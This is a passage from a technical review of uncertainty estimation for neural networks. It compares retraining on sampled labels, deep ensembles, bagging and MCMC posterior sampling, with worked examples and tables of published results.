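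They did not compare their method with the usual alternatives that take less computation, three of which they name. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units each time the network makes a prediction. A deep ensemble trains several networks from different random starting weights. The Laplace approximation fits a normal distribution around the trained weights, based on the curvature of the loss. Comparing with any of these on MNIST would at least have shown whether a mutual information of 0.0002 or 0.17 is more typical.

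### Better predictions from retrained models

Wang and Holmes tested the version that adds sampled labels in batches and refits. They compared it with an exact posterior only on the one-dimensional regression problem with a gap in the training data. The model is a Gaussian process, a distribution over whole functions for which the posterior has a formula. Their plots show that the 80% intervals from retraining closely match the exact ones. An ensemble that varied only in its random starting functions gave intervals that were too narrow, especially where there were data. The close match is a success, but the model is linear in its 200 parameters, so the test avoids most of the difficulties of a neural network.

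In their classification tests, Wang and Holmes evaluated predictions on 30 small tabular datasets, each with at most 2,000 examples, using two kinds of model. Boosted trees are a sequence of decision trees in which each tree corrects the errors of those before it. Stacking combines the predictions of several models, in this case trees and neural networks. They compared the original model with bagging, which refits the model to bootstrap resamples of the real data and averages the results, and with the average of the models retrained on sampled labels.

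| Model and measure | Original | Bagging | Retrained on sampled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted trees, log loss | 0.215 | 0.207 | 0.200 |
| Boosted trees, accuracy | 90.4% | 90.7% | 90.9% |
| Stacking, log loss | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.185 |
| Stacking, accuracy | 91.0% | 91.3% | 91.5% |

Retraining reduced the log loss by about 3% compared with bagging. This improvement is small but statistically significant for both models, whereas the gain in accuracy over bagging is not significant for stacking. Two of the 30 datasets account for around 70% of the gain in log loss over the original stacking model, so the typical gain was smaller than it looks. On those two datasets, the original model's log loss varied greatly between random splits of the data.

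These gains don't require a spread of the right width, because averaging any set of reasonable models tends to reduce overconfidence, whether or not the models are draws from a posterior. For stacking, Wang and Holmes added a single batch of sampled labels as large as the training set. With identical pictures, that procedure gives only about half the correct standard deviation, yet the averaged predictions improved. For boosted trees, they chose the batch size and the number of labels that gave the best log loss on validation data, which is sensible for prediction but doesn't aim for the correct spread.

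Wang and Holmes also tested the method on nine regression datasets, applying it to the settings of Gaussian processes, such as how quickly the function may vary. With 300 training examples, retraining ranked 1.1 on average among four methods, although the differences in score were often small.

### Coverage with diffusion models

The best evidence about the spread in neural networks comes from the diffusion models of Wang and Holmes. The models predict what happens to one variable if someone sets another to a chosen value, given a diagram of which variables influence which. Eight of the datasets are artificial, so for these the true average outcome is known, and one can count how often a 90% interval contains it. They repeated each experiment 30 times, and the figures below are averages over the eight datasets.

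| Method | Coverage, 100 examples | Width, 100 examples | Coverage, 1,000 examples | Width, 1,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 29% | 0.11 | 54% | 0.08 |
| Bagging | 72% | 0.38 | 84% | 0.18 |
| Parametric bootstrap | 72% | 0.36 | 86% | 0.23 |
| Sampled labels in batches | 88% | 0.50 | 86% | 0.19 |

With 100 examples, the batch method is clearly better. With 1,000, the parametric bootstrap has the same coverage, but its intervals are about 20% wider. These results are averages, and on the worst dataset the batch method's intervals contained the true value only 67% of the time with 1,000 examples. Wang and Holmes caution against expecting exactly 90% coverage here, because setting a variable by hand produces inputs unlike those in the training data.

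The deep ensemble had the second-best predictions, with an average rank of 1.9 out of five at both sizes, but its intervals were far too narrow. The parametric bootstrap predicted worse than the ensemble but had much better coverage, so good predictions are poor evidence of a good spread. The batch method also had the best predictions, with average ranks of 1.0 and 1.2. On brain-scan data, where the true answer is unknown, it matched bagging on one of two measures and was slightly better on the other.

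Coverage does not show that the method reproduces a posterior either, since Wang and Holmes had no posterior for these networks. Coverage matters more to many users than matching a posterior, but these intervals are for an average outcome, not a class probability, so the result may not carry over to classifiers. Wang and colleagues prove that intervals from predictive resampling can systematically contain the truth too rarely when the updates are not carefully tuned.

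### Whether a sampler can find a network's posterior

Zhumekenov and colleagues acknowledge that their single NUTS chain covers only one region of a posterior that may have several. They did this deliberately, because retraining also stays near its starting point. The 20-parameter test therefore does not measure uncertainty about which region is the right one.

In 2021, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues made the most ambitious attempt to sample the whole posterior. For *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, they ran Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 512 specialised chips. For one network, which classified small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset into ten classes, each sample took about 70,000 gradient calculations over the whole training set, and the three chains together used as much computation as 60 million passes through the data.

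The R̂ statistic was used to check whether the chains had converged. It compares the variance of all chains pooled together with the average variance within each chain, and a value near 1 means that the chains agree. For the class probabilities, R̂ was below 1.1 in about 91% of cases on CIFAR-10 and 98% on a set of film reviews. R̂ was also low for most of the weights, but it was very high for some, so the chains had explored different regions in those directions.

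The sampled networks predicted better than a single network trained in the ordinary way. Deep ensembles had similar scores on CIFAR-10 but gave more confident predictions. On artificially corrupted images, the sampled networks did worse than ordinary ones.

In *This paper claims to sample the Bayesian posterior of NN training*, Lucius Bushnaq argues that the chains probably did not cover the posterior. He argues that Bayesian updating should generalise at least as well as ordinary training, and he reads the paper as finding the opposite. He thinks agreement between predictions is not enough to show coverage, because the posterior is a distribution over weights. The chains might jump rapidly between regions and spend too little time in the large ones, which contain the simple solutions that generalise well.

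Parts of this argument are weak. The sampled networks did worse only on the corrupted images, and Bayesian updating guarantees nothing about test data that differ from the training data. Rapid jumping is also an unlikely cause, because the accept-or-reject step ensures that a chain moving freely between regions visits each in the right proportion. A chain getting stuck is the more plausible failure. But Bushnaq is right that agreement is not proof, since three chains can agree because they have all missed the same region.

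Disagreement between weights doesn't prove failure either, because two chains may have found the same function with its hidden units in a different order. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) also reports good agreement in the outputs and weaker agreement in the weights, and attributes this partly to such symmetries. Adjustments that improved agreement in the weights did not appreciably change the predictions.

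Newer work has made sampling much faster but has not settled this question. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), in *Position*, argue that sampling now takes about as long as the training that precedes it. They cite an 11.2-million-parameter network on which sampling reached 91% accuracy on CIFAR-10, against 90% for a deep ensemble. They also concede that nobody can guarantee convergence for large networks, that checks on the weights are uninformative, and that checks on the predictions can make the chains look more alike than they are. Their case for sampling rests mostly on predictive scores, which have the same weakness here as in the tests of Wang and Holmes.

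Chains can stay close to where they started. *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes* (2026) compared four chains for each of several samplers. On a medium-sized network, one sampler's chains reached the same noise level from every starting point, while another's stayed near the trained network they started from. Starting from trained networks is now common because it immediately puts the chains in a region of high probability. Running many chains from different starting points covers more regions but doesn't show how much weight each region deserves. *The MCMC convergence graph* (2026) explains that the share of chains that end in a region depends on the starting points and the sampler as well as on the posterior.

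Since retraining on sampled labels is itself local, a good reference for a single region would already be useful. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, propose testing samplers on this narrower task. They point out that the usual convergence guarantees limit how steeply the log posterior may change, and that even simple multilayer networks break these limits. Their test uses deep linear networks, which only multiply their inputs by one matrix after another. For these, mathematicians have calculated how the volume of nearly optimal parameters around a solution shrinks as the permitted loss falls:

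volume ≈ c × ε^λ

Here ε is the permitted extra loss and c is a constant. The full formula can also contain a logarithmic factor. In an ordinary valley with d parameters, λ is d/2. It is smaller if the parameters can change in some directions with almost no effect on the loss. A sampler that explores the region correctly should recover the known λ. Hitchcock and Hoogland found that some samplers recovered useful local information in networks with up to about 100 million parameters. The best one rescaled its steps with a running average of squared gradients. Nobody seems to have tested retraining on sampled labels this way.

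A Bayesian comparison on MNIST also looks feasible now, though not with NUTS. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) estimates that NUTS would have needed weeks for its larger networks. But *On the Interplay of Priors and Overparametrization in Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* (2026) used a version of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo that calculates gradients from small batches of data to sample a CIFAR-10 network with 76,106 parameters, more than the MNIST network has. The sampling added only 25% to the computation needed to train a deep ensemble. This method would give an approximate reference, but it should be accurate enough to distinguish a mutual information of 0.0002 from one of 1.9.

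## Why the spread collapses, explodes or misses an error

On MNIST, the retrained copies either hardly differed or favoured different digits for the same image, depending on the preconditioner. Simple counts and models with one or two weights are enough to explain both failures, as well as errors that are harder to notice, in which the spread has a plausible size but is centred on the wrong value.

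### A class that never occurs

If all eight training pictures are cats, the fitted probability of "cat" is 1 and the spread is zero, whereas a Bayesian posterior with a uniform prior has a standard deviation of 0.09. Some uncertainty is reasonable, because even if only 72% of such pictures were cats, a sample of eight would be all cats 7% of the time. Running the procedure for longer doesn't increase the spread, because it never samples a label with a probability of zero.

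A softmax layer never gives a probability of exactly 1, but a network that fits its training labels closely comes near enough to shrink the spread. Suppose it gives "cat" a probability of 0.999 for the eight pictures. An urn that starts from this share has a standard deviation of 0.011, about a ninth of the Bayesian figure. This standard deviation is also hard to estimate, because in 98% of runs the first 80 sampled labels include no dog. With 100 copies, nearly the whole estimate therefore depends on about two of them.

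One remedy is to add an imaginary cat and an imaginary dog to the counts before sampling starts, which gives the urn a uniform prior. The equivalent for a network is label smoothing. With two classes and a smoothing level ε, it lowers the training target for the observed class from 1 to 1 − ε/2. To match the imaginary pair, ε has to be 2/(n + 2), where n is the number of training examples that resemble the input. That is 0.2 for eight pictures and 0.00025 for 8,000.

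Label smoothing normally uses the same ε for the whole dataset, so it can't be right for both. With ε = 0.1, the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.95 after 8,000 cats and no dogs, and 95% of its runs end between 0.945 and 0.955. The true share of cats is almost certainly above 0.999, which is outside that range. Without smoothing, the runs would have no spread, but their value would be nearly correct.

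Label smoothing also has to stop once sampling begins. Smoothing the sampled labels too lowers the average target at a probability of 0.95 to 0.905, and every run drifts towards 0.5.

### Softening an overconfident network

Temperature scaling softens the probabilities after training by dividing all logits by a single number T, chosen to minimise the log loss on held-out examples. With two classes, T = 2.35 turns a probability of 0.999 into 0.95, so the less likely label is sampled about once in 20 draws instead of once in 1,000. But the same T also turns 0.9 into 0.72, which makes the prediction less accurate if 0.9 was right for that input.

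Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove that temperature scaling performs worse the more the classes overlap, meaning that similar inputs can have different labels. With a very large number of classes, it becomes no better than random. They also prove that a version of Mixup, which trains on blends of examples, can give reasonably good calibration in such cases. Sampled labels should vary most where classes overlap, so a single temperature is least reliable where the method depends on it.

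The temperature T must also stay in the loss during retraining. If the labels come from the softened probability of 0.95 but the loss still uses the unsoftened 0.999, the average push on the logit is −0.049 instead of zero.

Held-out data can't solve the missing-class problem either, because they usually come from the same collection as the training data, and a class absent from one is likely to be rare or absent in the other. Calibration also corrects only the runs' starting probability, not the size of their steps.

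### Small changes in weights, large changes in logits

With the fixed diagonal preconditioner on MNIST, the typical weight varied by only 0.012 between copies, while the logits varied by about 10. Small weight changes can add up to a large change in a logit if they all push it in the same direction. The network's last layer computes each logit from 84 inputs. If every input is 1 and the 84 weights change by 0.012 independently, the logit typically changes by 0.11. If the weights all change in the same direction, the logit changes by about 1, and earlier layers can magnify the effect.

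A diagonal preconditioner promotes such joint movements because it doesn't account for how weights interact. If m weights always receive the same gradient, together they move the logit m times as far as they should.

The smaller steps that Zhumekenov and colleagues used on MNIST can't fix this for a whole network. Multiplying every step by 0.05 is exactly right for a group of 20 such weights. In a group of 200, the logit still moves ten times too far, while a weight that acts alone moves only a twentieth as far as it should.

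The estimate of the diagonal was also crude. Zhumekenov and colleagues found that more than half of its entries were zero. They added only 0.0001 to each entry before dividing, so the gradient of a weight with a zero entry was multiplied by 10,000, before the overall step size reduced it. This has no effect while the gradient is also zero, but a unit that was inactive for every image may become active as the network changes during a run. They suspect that their activation function, ReLU, contributed to the problem. ReLU outputs zero for all negative inputs, and an inactive unit passes on no gradient.

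Another possible cause is that the fixed estimate used the real labels of 6,000 validation images. When the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.999, the squared gradient for that class's logit is 0.000001 with the real label. The Fisher information, which averages over labels drawn from the network, is 0.001, and nearly all of it comes from the one label in a thousand that contradicts the prediction. If the validation images that affect a weight include no such label, the weight's steps are about ten times too large.

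An oversized step can be hard to reverse. For example, if a copy gives "cat" a probability of 0.999 (a logit of 6.9) and its steps are 20 times the gradient, a single sampled "dog" lowers the logit to −13, where "dog" is almost certain. Nearly every later label is then "dog", so the copy stays there. This would explain why each MNIST copy was confident in its answer but the copies disagreed with each other.

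Zhumekenov and colleagues recommend smooth activation functions and a preconditioner called KFAC, but tried neither on MNIST. KFAC approximates each layer's information matrix by combining two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. In the largest layer of the MNIST network, this would replace more than a billion entries with about 82,000. It would still account for interactions between weights in the same layer, but not between layers.

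A large swing can be correct, because a posterior should be wide where the data contain little information. A useful check is to measure how well each copy fits the real training labels. A draw from the posterior should still fit them reasonably well, but the score-based runs don't use those labels after the start, so a copy can end up contradicting them.

### Inputs that the runs never visit

Labels sampled only at training inputs affect predictions elsewhere through the way the network extrapolates. Consider a model whose logit is a straight-line function of one input x, with all its training examples at x = −1 and x = 1. If the logits at these two points vary independently between copies, each with variance v, the variance at any other x is

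v(1 + x²)/2

At x = 3 this is 5v, so the spread grows outside the data, as it should. At x = 0 it is v/2, which is less than at the training points, even though nobody has observed a label there. The copies give similar predictions in the gap only because each is restricted to a straight line. If the true probability rises and falls between the two points, those predictions are similar but wrong.

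Rare groups cause a similar problem. Wang and Holmes describe a parametric bootstrap that simulates the inputs as well as the labels. If a group makes up one case in 1,000 and the dataset has 500 cases, 61% of the simulated datasets contain no member of the group. The copies trained on them may show no meaningful variation for that group, although its uncertainty is the greatest. Longer runs fix this if the source of inputs contains the group, since 10,000 sampled cases almost always include some members. If the runs draw from 500 training inputs that contain no members, they will never include the group, however long they are.

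Wu and Williamson argue that deep ensembles make an equally unrealistic assumption about future inputs. They start from the Bayesian bootstrap, which gives each training example a random weight and treats all future data as repeats of past data. Under certain conditions, a network that can fit every training label and trains for long enough converges to a boundary with the greatest possible margin around the training examples, whatever their weights. Any solution of the Bayesian bootstrap is then also a possible solution of a deep ensemble.

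They conclude that a deep ensemble implicitly assumes that future pictures will only repeat the old ones. This conclusion goes a little further than the proof, which shows that both methods can reach the same solutions but not that they reach them equally often.

Their remedy, MixupMP, adds new pictures to the imagined future:

1. Take a batch of real images, crop or flip them at random, and keep their labels.
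2. Blend random pairs of these images, and blend their labels in the same proportions. A picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label of 0.7 for "cat" and 0.3 for "dog".
3. Take a training step on the loss for the real images plus r times the loss for the blends.
4. Continue until training ends, then train more networks in the same way from other random starting weights.

Setting r = 0 gives a deep ensemble. At the other extreme, a Mixup ensemble trains only on blends. Wu and Williamson compared ensembles of four networks on CIFAR-10 and on a version of its test images with 19 kinds of artificial corruption, such as noise and blur.

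| Method | Accuracy | Log loss | Calibration error | Accuracy, corrupted | Log loss, corrupted | Calibration error, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 96.8% | 0.109 | 0.8% | 77.0% | 0.897 | 10.3% |
| MixupMP, r = 0.1 | 97.1% | 0.097 | 0.5% | 82.0% | 0.604 | 4.1% |
| MixupMP, r = 1 | 97.8% | 0.085 | 1.7% | 85.1% | 0.484 | 1.0% |
| Mixup ensemble | 97.6% | 0.172 | 9.7% | 82.9% | 0.589 | 9.3% |

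MixupMP improves the predictions, especially for corrupted images. But too much blending makes the networks underconfident, and the best amount depends on the test data. On CIFAR-100, MixupMP with r = 1 raised the calibration error on ordinary images from 3.1% to 5.5% but lowered it on corrupted images from 7.7% to 2.4%.

Wu and Williamson also tested a method that uses held-out images to decide which classes need blending. With random dropout in place of the ensemble, its calibration error on CIFAR-100 was 2.1% on ordinary images but 11.9% on corrupted ones, so good calibration on familiar images evidently doesn't carry over to unfamiliar ones. The dropout version of MixupMP with r = 1 had errors of 4.2% and 3.3%, respectively.

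All these scores are for averaged predictions, and there is reason to doubt that MixupMP gives the right spread. In a full martingale posterior, each copy would train on different imagined future data. Wu and Williamson simplified the method by replacing the examples' random weights with their averages, so all copies draw from the same mixture of real and blended images. More data then pull the copies together, as with labels drawn at a fixed probability, and most of the remaining spread comes from the copies' random starting weights. The blended labels also train every copy to give the same intermediate probabilities, which raises the entropy of each copy's predictions without making the copies disagree.

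One could instead use the blended images as inputs and sample their labels from the network. The labels would then depend on how the network extrapolates, and if it gave one class a probability of 0.999 on a meaningless blend, the spread would collapse there too. Wang and Holmes call the need to choose a source of inputs a main limitation of their method. Even a pretrained generative model can only supply the kinds of inputs it has learned to produce.

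### When the average moves

Repeated refitting can shift the average prediction even if the sampling is correct. Suppose regularisation, which favours small weights, shrinks every logit by 1% at each refit. A run that samples six labels for every real one, in batches of a tenth of the dataset, has 60 refits, enough to lower a class probability of 0.9 to 0.77. Unfinished training can have the opposite effect. If it raises every logit by 1% per refit, 0.9 becomes 0.98. The Bregman objective prevents this kind of memorisation but doesn't cancel a separate penalty on the weights.

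The theorem of Wang and Holmes allows a small amount of drift. When there are j labels, the average update may be no larger than

(posterior standard deviation) / j^(1 + δ)

for some positive δ. These shifts get smaller fast enough that their sum stays small. For 10,000 real labels and δ = 0.5, they add up to at most about 2% of the posterior standard deviation. A fixed shrinkage of 1% per refit violates the condition because it never gets smaller.

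Comparing the copies' average prediction with the original network's prediction for the same input can reveal drift. Suppose the original network gives 0.90, and 100 copies average 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.10. The average has a standard error of 0.10/√100 = 0.01, so the gap of 0.04 is too large to be chance. For the score-based method, comparing the average weights with the starting weights is better, because the average probability can change even if the weights don't drift.

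A single run on soft labels takes less computation than repeated runs on sampled labels. Soft labels taken from the current network contribute no gradient, so any change in the network must come from regularisation or unfinished training. This test misses the bias of optimisers such as Adam, which appears only with random labels.

Shifting all the copies back to the original average only partly corrects for drift, because drift also distorts the spread. Once a run has drifted from 0.9 to 0.77, its sampled labels vary more than they should.

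### Errors that every copy shares

A procedure can pass all these checks and still be confidently wrong, because sampled labels repeat whatever mistakes the network makes. Suppose that in a hospital's training scans, every displaced fracture happens to come from a ward that places a metal marker beside the arm, and no other scan has a marker. Of the patients with a displaced fracture, 95% needed a cast, compared with 5% of the others. Let the network's logit be

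a × marker + b × displacement

where each feature counts as 1 if present and −1 if absent. The data determine that a + b is 2.94, which gives a probability of 0.95. They don't determine how to divide this sum between the two weights.

Suppose training has put all the weight on the marker, so a = 2.94 and b = 0. For a patient whose scan shows a marker but no displacement, the network gives a 0.95 probability of needing a cast, but the true probability is 0.05.

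Retraining doesn't reveal the problem. The two features have the same value in every training scan, so each sampled label changes a and b by the same amount, whether or not the steps use a diagonal preconditioner. The logit for the new scan, a − b, therefore stays at 2.94, so every copy gives a class probability of 0.95 and the spread is exactly zero. A Bayesian with standard normal priors on both weights would remain uncertain about a − b, with a 95% interval for the class probability from 0.06 to 0.94.

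Bayesian inference can't help if the model can't represent the truth. If the marker were the network's only input, the posterior from 10,000 scans would also be centred on 0.95, with a standard deviation of 0.002.

Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, trained a deep ensemble on a curve that oscillates rapidly on the left, where the data contain almost no noise. Regularisation kept the networks from following the oscillations, and they agreed on much the same wrong curve. The estimate of epistemic uncertainty therefore stayed low, and the networks' errors inflated the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty instead. A network's expected loss consists of noise, bias and variance, and the spread measures only variance.

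They recommend treating such estimates as a lower bound on the uncertainty that more knowledge could remove, and checking for bias separately. For retrained copies, even this lower bound is reliable only if the spread has not exploded.

Bagging, which starts the runs from different resamples of the real data, doesn't correct this kind of error, because no resample of the hospital's scans contains a marker without a displacement. Bagging helps when the intervals are centred correctly but have the wrong width. Wang and colleagues simulated future data with half the correct variance and found that nominal 95% intervals contained the true mean between 77% and 86% of the time. Bagging raised this to at least 97%.

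But bagging also widens intervals that were already about right. In a regression where the noise model was correct, it made the intervals for the nonzero coefficients almost four times as wide but raised their coverage only from 90.5% to 91.4%.

Hoarau proposes a test that can detect shared errors. It groups inputs for which the copies give the same set of probabilities, then compares the variance of those probabilities with their average squared distance from the observed frequency. If two copies give 0.85 and 0.95 for a group of inputs, and only half of the group belongs to the class, the variance is 0.0025 but the average squared distance is 0.1625. The difference, 0.16, is the square of the copies' shared error of 0.4.

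However, this test doesn't check the width of the spread. If the observed frequency were 0.9, the two copies would pass, but so would copies that give 0.8 and 1. The hospital's network would also pass if the test scans came from the same hospital, because none of those scans would show a marker without a displacement.

Real labels for the unusual scans would expose the error quickly. Suppose doctors examine five patients whose scans show a marker but no displacement, and find that at least four need no cast. If each patient had a 0.95 probability of needing a cast, as the network predicts, the chance of such a result would be about one in 33,000.

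## Variation from sampled labels, from resampled data and from random seeds

Retrained copies of a network usually give somewhat different class probabilities if they start from different random weights, even when they are trained on the same data. One therefore has to find out how much of the spread in their predictions comes from the sampled labels and how much from the starting weights before treating it as epistemic uncertainty.

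### Labels, examples and seeds

Besides the labels, one can vary the training examples or the random seed. The seed is a number that determines the starting weights, the order of the examples and other random parts of training.

| What differs between copies | Usual name | What the spread estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Labels drawn from the network's probabilities | Parametric bootstrap, predictive resampling | How much the prediction depends on chance in the labels, if the network's probabilities are right |
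| Training examples, redrawn or reweighted | Nonparametric bootstrap, bagging | How much the prediction would vary if someone collected the data again |
| Random seed | Deep ensemble | How much the prediction would vary if someone trained again on the same data |

In the nonparametric bootstrap, Efron's original version, every redrawn example keeps its real label. A smoother variant keeps every example but gives each a random weight from a Dirichlet distribution. For the six cats and two dogs, the cats' share of the total weight follows a Beta(6,2) distribution, so refitting each copy once with its own random weights gives the same spread as running the urn forever. Changing the seed has no effect in that example, because only one probability fits best and training finds it from any start.

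Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed training several networks, five by default, on the whole dataset and averaging their probabilities. Each network has its own starting weights and its own order of examples. The authors also tried bagging, which trains each network on a dataset resampled with replacement, but it made the predictions worse, probably because each resampled dataset contains only about 63% of the distinct examples. They aimed for reliable estimates of predictive uncertainty, but nothing in the procedure makes the spread of the networks' predictions match the width of a posterior.

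### A data part and a seed part

Jain and Bates train a network for every combination of several reweighted datasets and several seeds. The mutual information of the whole grid is the sum of two parts:

data part = H(average of all networks) − average over datasets of H(average over seeds)

seed part = average over datasets of [H(average over seeds) − average over seeds of H(each network)]

Suppose that four networks give these probabilities of "cat" for one picture:

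| | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset A | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Dataset B | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The overall average of 0.5 has an entropy of 0.693 nats, the two dataset averages each have 0.611, and the individual networks have 0.509 on average. The data part is therefore 0.693 − 0.611 = 0.082 nats, and the seed part is 0.611 − 0.509 = 0.102 nats.

Changing the dataset and changing the seed each shift the probability by 0.4 here, but the seed part is larger because it also includes any effect that depends on the combination of the two. In an extreme case, dataset A might give 0.9 with the first seed and 0.1 with the second, while dataset B gives 0.1 and 0.9. Both datasets then average 0.5, so the data part is zero and the seed part is 0.368, although one could just as well attribute the variation to the data.

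### What the theory supports

Jain and Bates also derive a formula for the Bayesian mutual information in large datasets. With K classes, it is

MI ≈ (1/2n) Σₖ σₖ² / pₖ

where pₖ is the true probability of class k and σₖ²/n is the posterior variance of that probability. They calculate σₖ² from the Fisher information I and the gradient g of pₖ with respect to the parameters, as gᵀI⁻¹g. The proof expands the entropy around the average prediction. The linear term averages to zero, and the second derivative for each class is −1/pₖ, which leaves half the variance divided by the probability.

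When the pictures are identical, σₖ² is pₖ(1 − pₖ), so the sum is K − 1 and the mutual information is about (K − 1)/(2n), whatever the class probabilities are. With two classes and eight pictures, this gives 0.0625 nats. The exact value for the Beta(6,2) posterior is 0.057.

Jain and Bates then prove that the ratio of the bootstrap's mutual information to the Bayesian one tends to 1 as the dataset grows, whether the bootstrap redraws the examples or reweights them. The proof assumes that the model is correct, that the data identify its parameters, and that training finds the best fit very accurately. Under these assumptions, every seed leads to almost the same fit, so the part due to seeds is negligible. The theorem therefore doesn't support a large seed part, and an experiment that finds one must violate at least one assumption. Jain and Bates acknowledge that the first two assumptions are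 doubtful for deep networks.

### The experiments

The experiments covered four classification tasks. Those on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet used image networks trained from scratch. The skin-lesion experiment used a small network trained on features from a pretrained one, and the news-article experiment used a fine-tuned small language model. Each task except ImageNet used 25 reweighted datasets with 25 seeds per dataset, plus a deep ensemble of 25 networks trained on the original data, for a total of 650 networks per task. ImageNet used ten reweighted datasets with ten seeds per dataset, plus an ensemble of ten, for a total of 110 networks.

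The ratios below are slopes of lines fitted through the origin across test inputs. The last column uses reweighted data.

| Task | Training examples | Data part / seed part, reweighted | Data part / seed part, redrawn | Deep ensemble / seed part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.98 |
| ImageNet | 1.28 million | 0.30 | not tested | 0.92 |
| Skin lesions | 900 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
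| News articles | 120,000 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.88 |

The seed part is larger in every case. Cutting CIFAR-10 to 5% of its images raised the ratio only from 0.11 to 0.21. The true ratios are probably lower, because each dataset's average over a limited number of seeds still contains some seed variation. When the spread is small, this adds about 1/25 to the ratio, or 1/10 for ImageNet. Subtracting it would put CIFAR-10 at 0.07 and ImageNet at 0.20.

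The deep ensemble's mutual information was also close to the seed part, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 across inputs. Jain and Bates conclude that deep ensembles capture most of the epistemic uncertainty, and suggest that a larger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than additional data would. Averaging more networks removes the seed's effect from the average prediction. Because this requires no new data, it is doubtful that all of the uncertainty from the seed is epistemic.

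The experiments may also understate the part of the variation that comes from the data. A network that can fit every training label may reach much the same fit however the examples are weighted. Redrawing the examples instead of reweighting them leaves some out entirely, and this doubled the ratio on CIFAR-10, but neither method adds new images. The CIFAR-10 networks were also far from fully trained, averaging 83% accuracy after 15 passes through the data. Longer training might have brought networks with different seeds closer together.

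In the diffusion models of Wang and Holmes, by contrast, resampling the data seems to have added more variation than changing the seed. With 100 examples, intervals from resampled data were more than three times as wide as those from new seeds alone, and with 1,000 they were about twice as wide. If width is proportional to the standard deviation, seeds alone produced about 9% of the variance of the resampled networks with 100 examples and 22% with 1,000. These models predict average outcomes instead of class probabilities, but the results show that seeds do not always cause most of the variation.

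Jiménez and colleagues avoided reweighting by simulating 20 new datasets for their regression problem and training ten networks on each. A deep ensemble underestimated the resulting variance because it left out the differences between datasets. Networks trained on bootstrap resamples still underestimated it, which suggests that resampling one dataset doesn't fully substitute for collecting new ones.

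### What a random start adds

The variation from random seeds can also reflect real ignorance that sampled labels don't reveal. In the hospital's data, where a metal marker always accompanies a displaced fracture, neither sampled labels nor reweighted examples change the difference between the two weights, a − b. All copies with the same initial weights therefore agree about a scan that shows a marker but no displacement.

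Suppose instead that each copy draws its starting weights from a standard normal distribution and trains by plain gradient steps without a penalty on the weights. The difference a − b then keeps its random starting value, and 95% of the copies give this scan a probability between 0.06 and 0.94. A Bayesian with standard normal priors gets the same interval. If the starting weights have a standard deviation of 0.1, the interval shrinks to between 0.43 and 0.57. The starting distribution acts as a prior here, although people usually choose its scale to make training work, not to express a belief about fractures.

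### Separating the labels from the seed

The obvious control is to train one group of copies that differ only in their seed and another group that differ only in their sampled labels.

Nilsen, Munthe-Kaas and colleagues (2021), in *A Comparison of the Delta Method and the Bootstrap in Deep Learning Classification*, ran a similar control with resampled data. They trained 100 networks from the same starting weights and 100 from different ones, always without shuffling the examples. The class probabilities varied more with different starts. On CIFAR-10, the standard deviation of test accuracy was about 0.5 percentage points with a shared start and 1 point with different starts. It was about 1.5 points among 16 networks trained on the original data and differing only in their starting weights.

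However, fixing the seed does not isolate the effect of the labels, because training can be unstable. In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) varied one source of randomness at a time and trained 100 CIFAR-10 networks for each. They measured how often two networks chose different classes for the same test image.

| What differed between networks | Disagreement |
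|---|---|
| Starting weights | 10.7% |
| Order of examples | 10.6% |
| Random cropping and flipping of images | 10.7% |
| Rounding in low-level calculations | 10.5% |
| All of these | 10.7% |
| One starting weight, by the smallest possible amount | 10.6% |

A change of less than a billionth in one weight had almost the same effect as all the other sources together. The effects of the sources aren't additive, because any small difference grows during training until the networks are about as far apart as they would get anyway. A single changed label could therefore have the same effect as a new seed, even if it carried no useful information about the picture. On MNIST, however, the tiny weight change caused 0.30% disagreement, compared with 0.56% for all sources together, and in a linear model it changed no predictions.

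The experiment therefore needs a third arm that keeps the labels and the seed the same and slightly changes only one starting weight. If the results vary as much in this arm as in the arm with different labels, the labels have no visible effect of their own.

A larger experiment can measure the effect of the labels directly. One trains S networks on each of several sets of sampled labels, with a new seed for every network, and averages the predictions within each set. Then

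variance due to labels ≈ variance of the set averages − (average variance within a set) / S

Suppose that seeds and instability give a class probability a standard deviation of 0.10, and the sampled labels add an independent 0.03. Copies that vary in both have a standard deviation of 0.104, only 4% more than without the sampled labels. A standard deviation estimated from 100 copies has a typical error of 7%, so comparing the totals would not detect the difference. If 20 networks are trained on each of 20 label sets, the averages for the sets have an expected variance of 0.0014. Subtracting 0.01/20, the variance that seeds and instability add to each average, leaves 0.0009, which gives the correct standard deviation of 0.03. This estimate is still rough for a single input, so it should be averaged over many inputs.

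No published test of sampled labels seems to include such an experiment. Wang and Holmes provide a partial control with a deep ensemble that doesn't use sampled labels. With 100 examples, its intervals were less than a quarter as wide as the batch method's, so most of the batch method's spread must come from the sampled labels and the refitting.

The score-based procedure starts every copy from the same network, so the starting weights do not vary. Small differences could still grow over a million steps. One can check this with pairs of runs that use the same inputs and the same random numbers for drawing labels but differ very slightly in one starting weight.

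### Where the bootstraps miss uncertainty

Wang and Holmes constructed two examples in which the standard bootstraps give too little spread. The nonparametric bootstrap fails when there are more dimensions than observations. Suppose someone records 1,000 measurements for each of 100 patients and wants the average of each measurement across patients. Every set of resampled averages is a weighted average of the same 100 patients' measurements, so it can vary in at most 99 directions. In the other 901 directions, the bootstrap shows no variation, as if the averages were known exactly.

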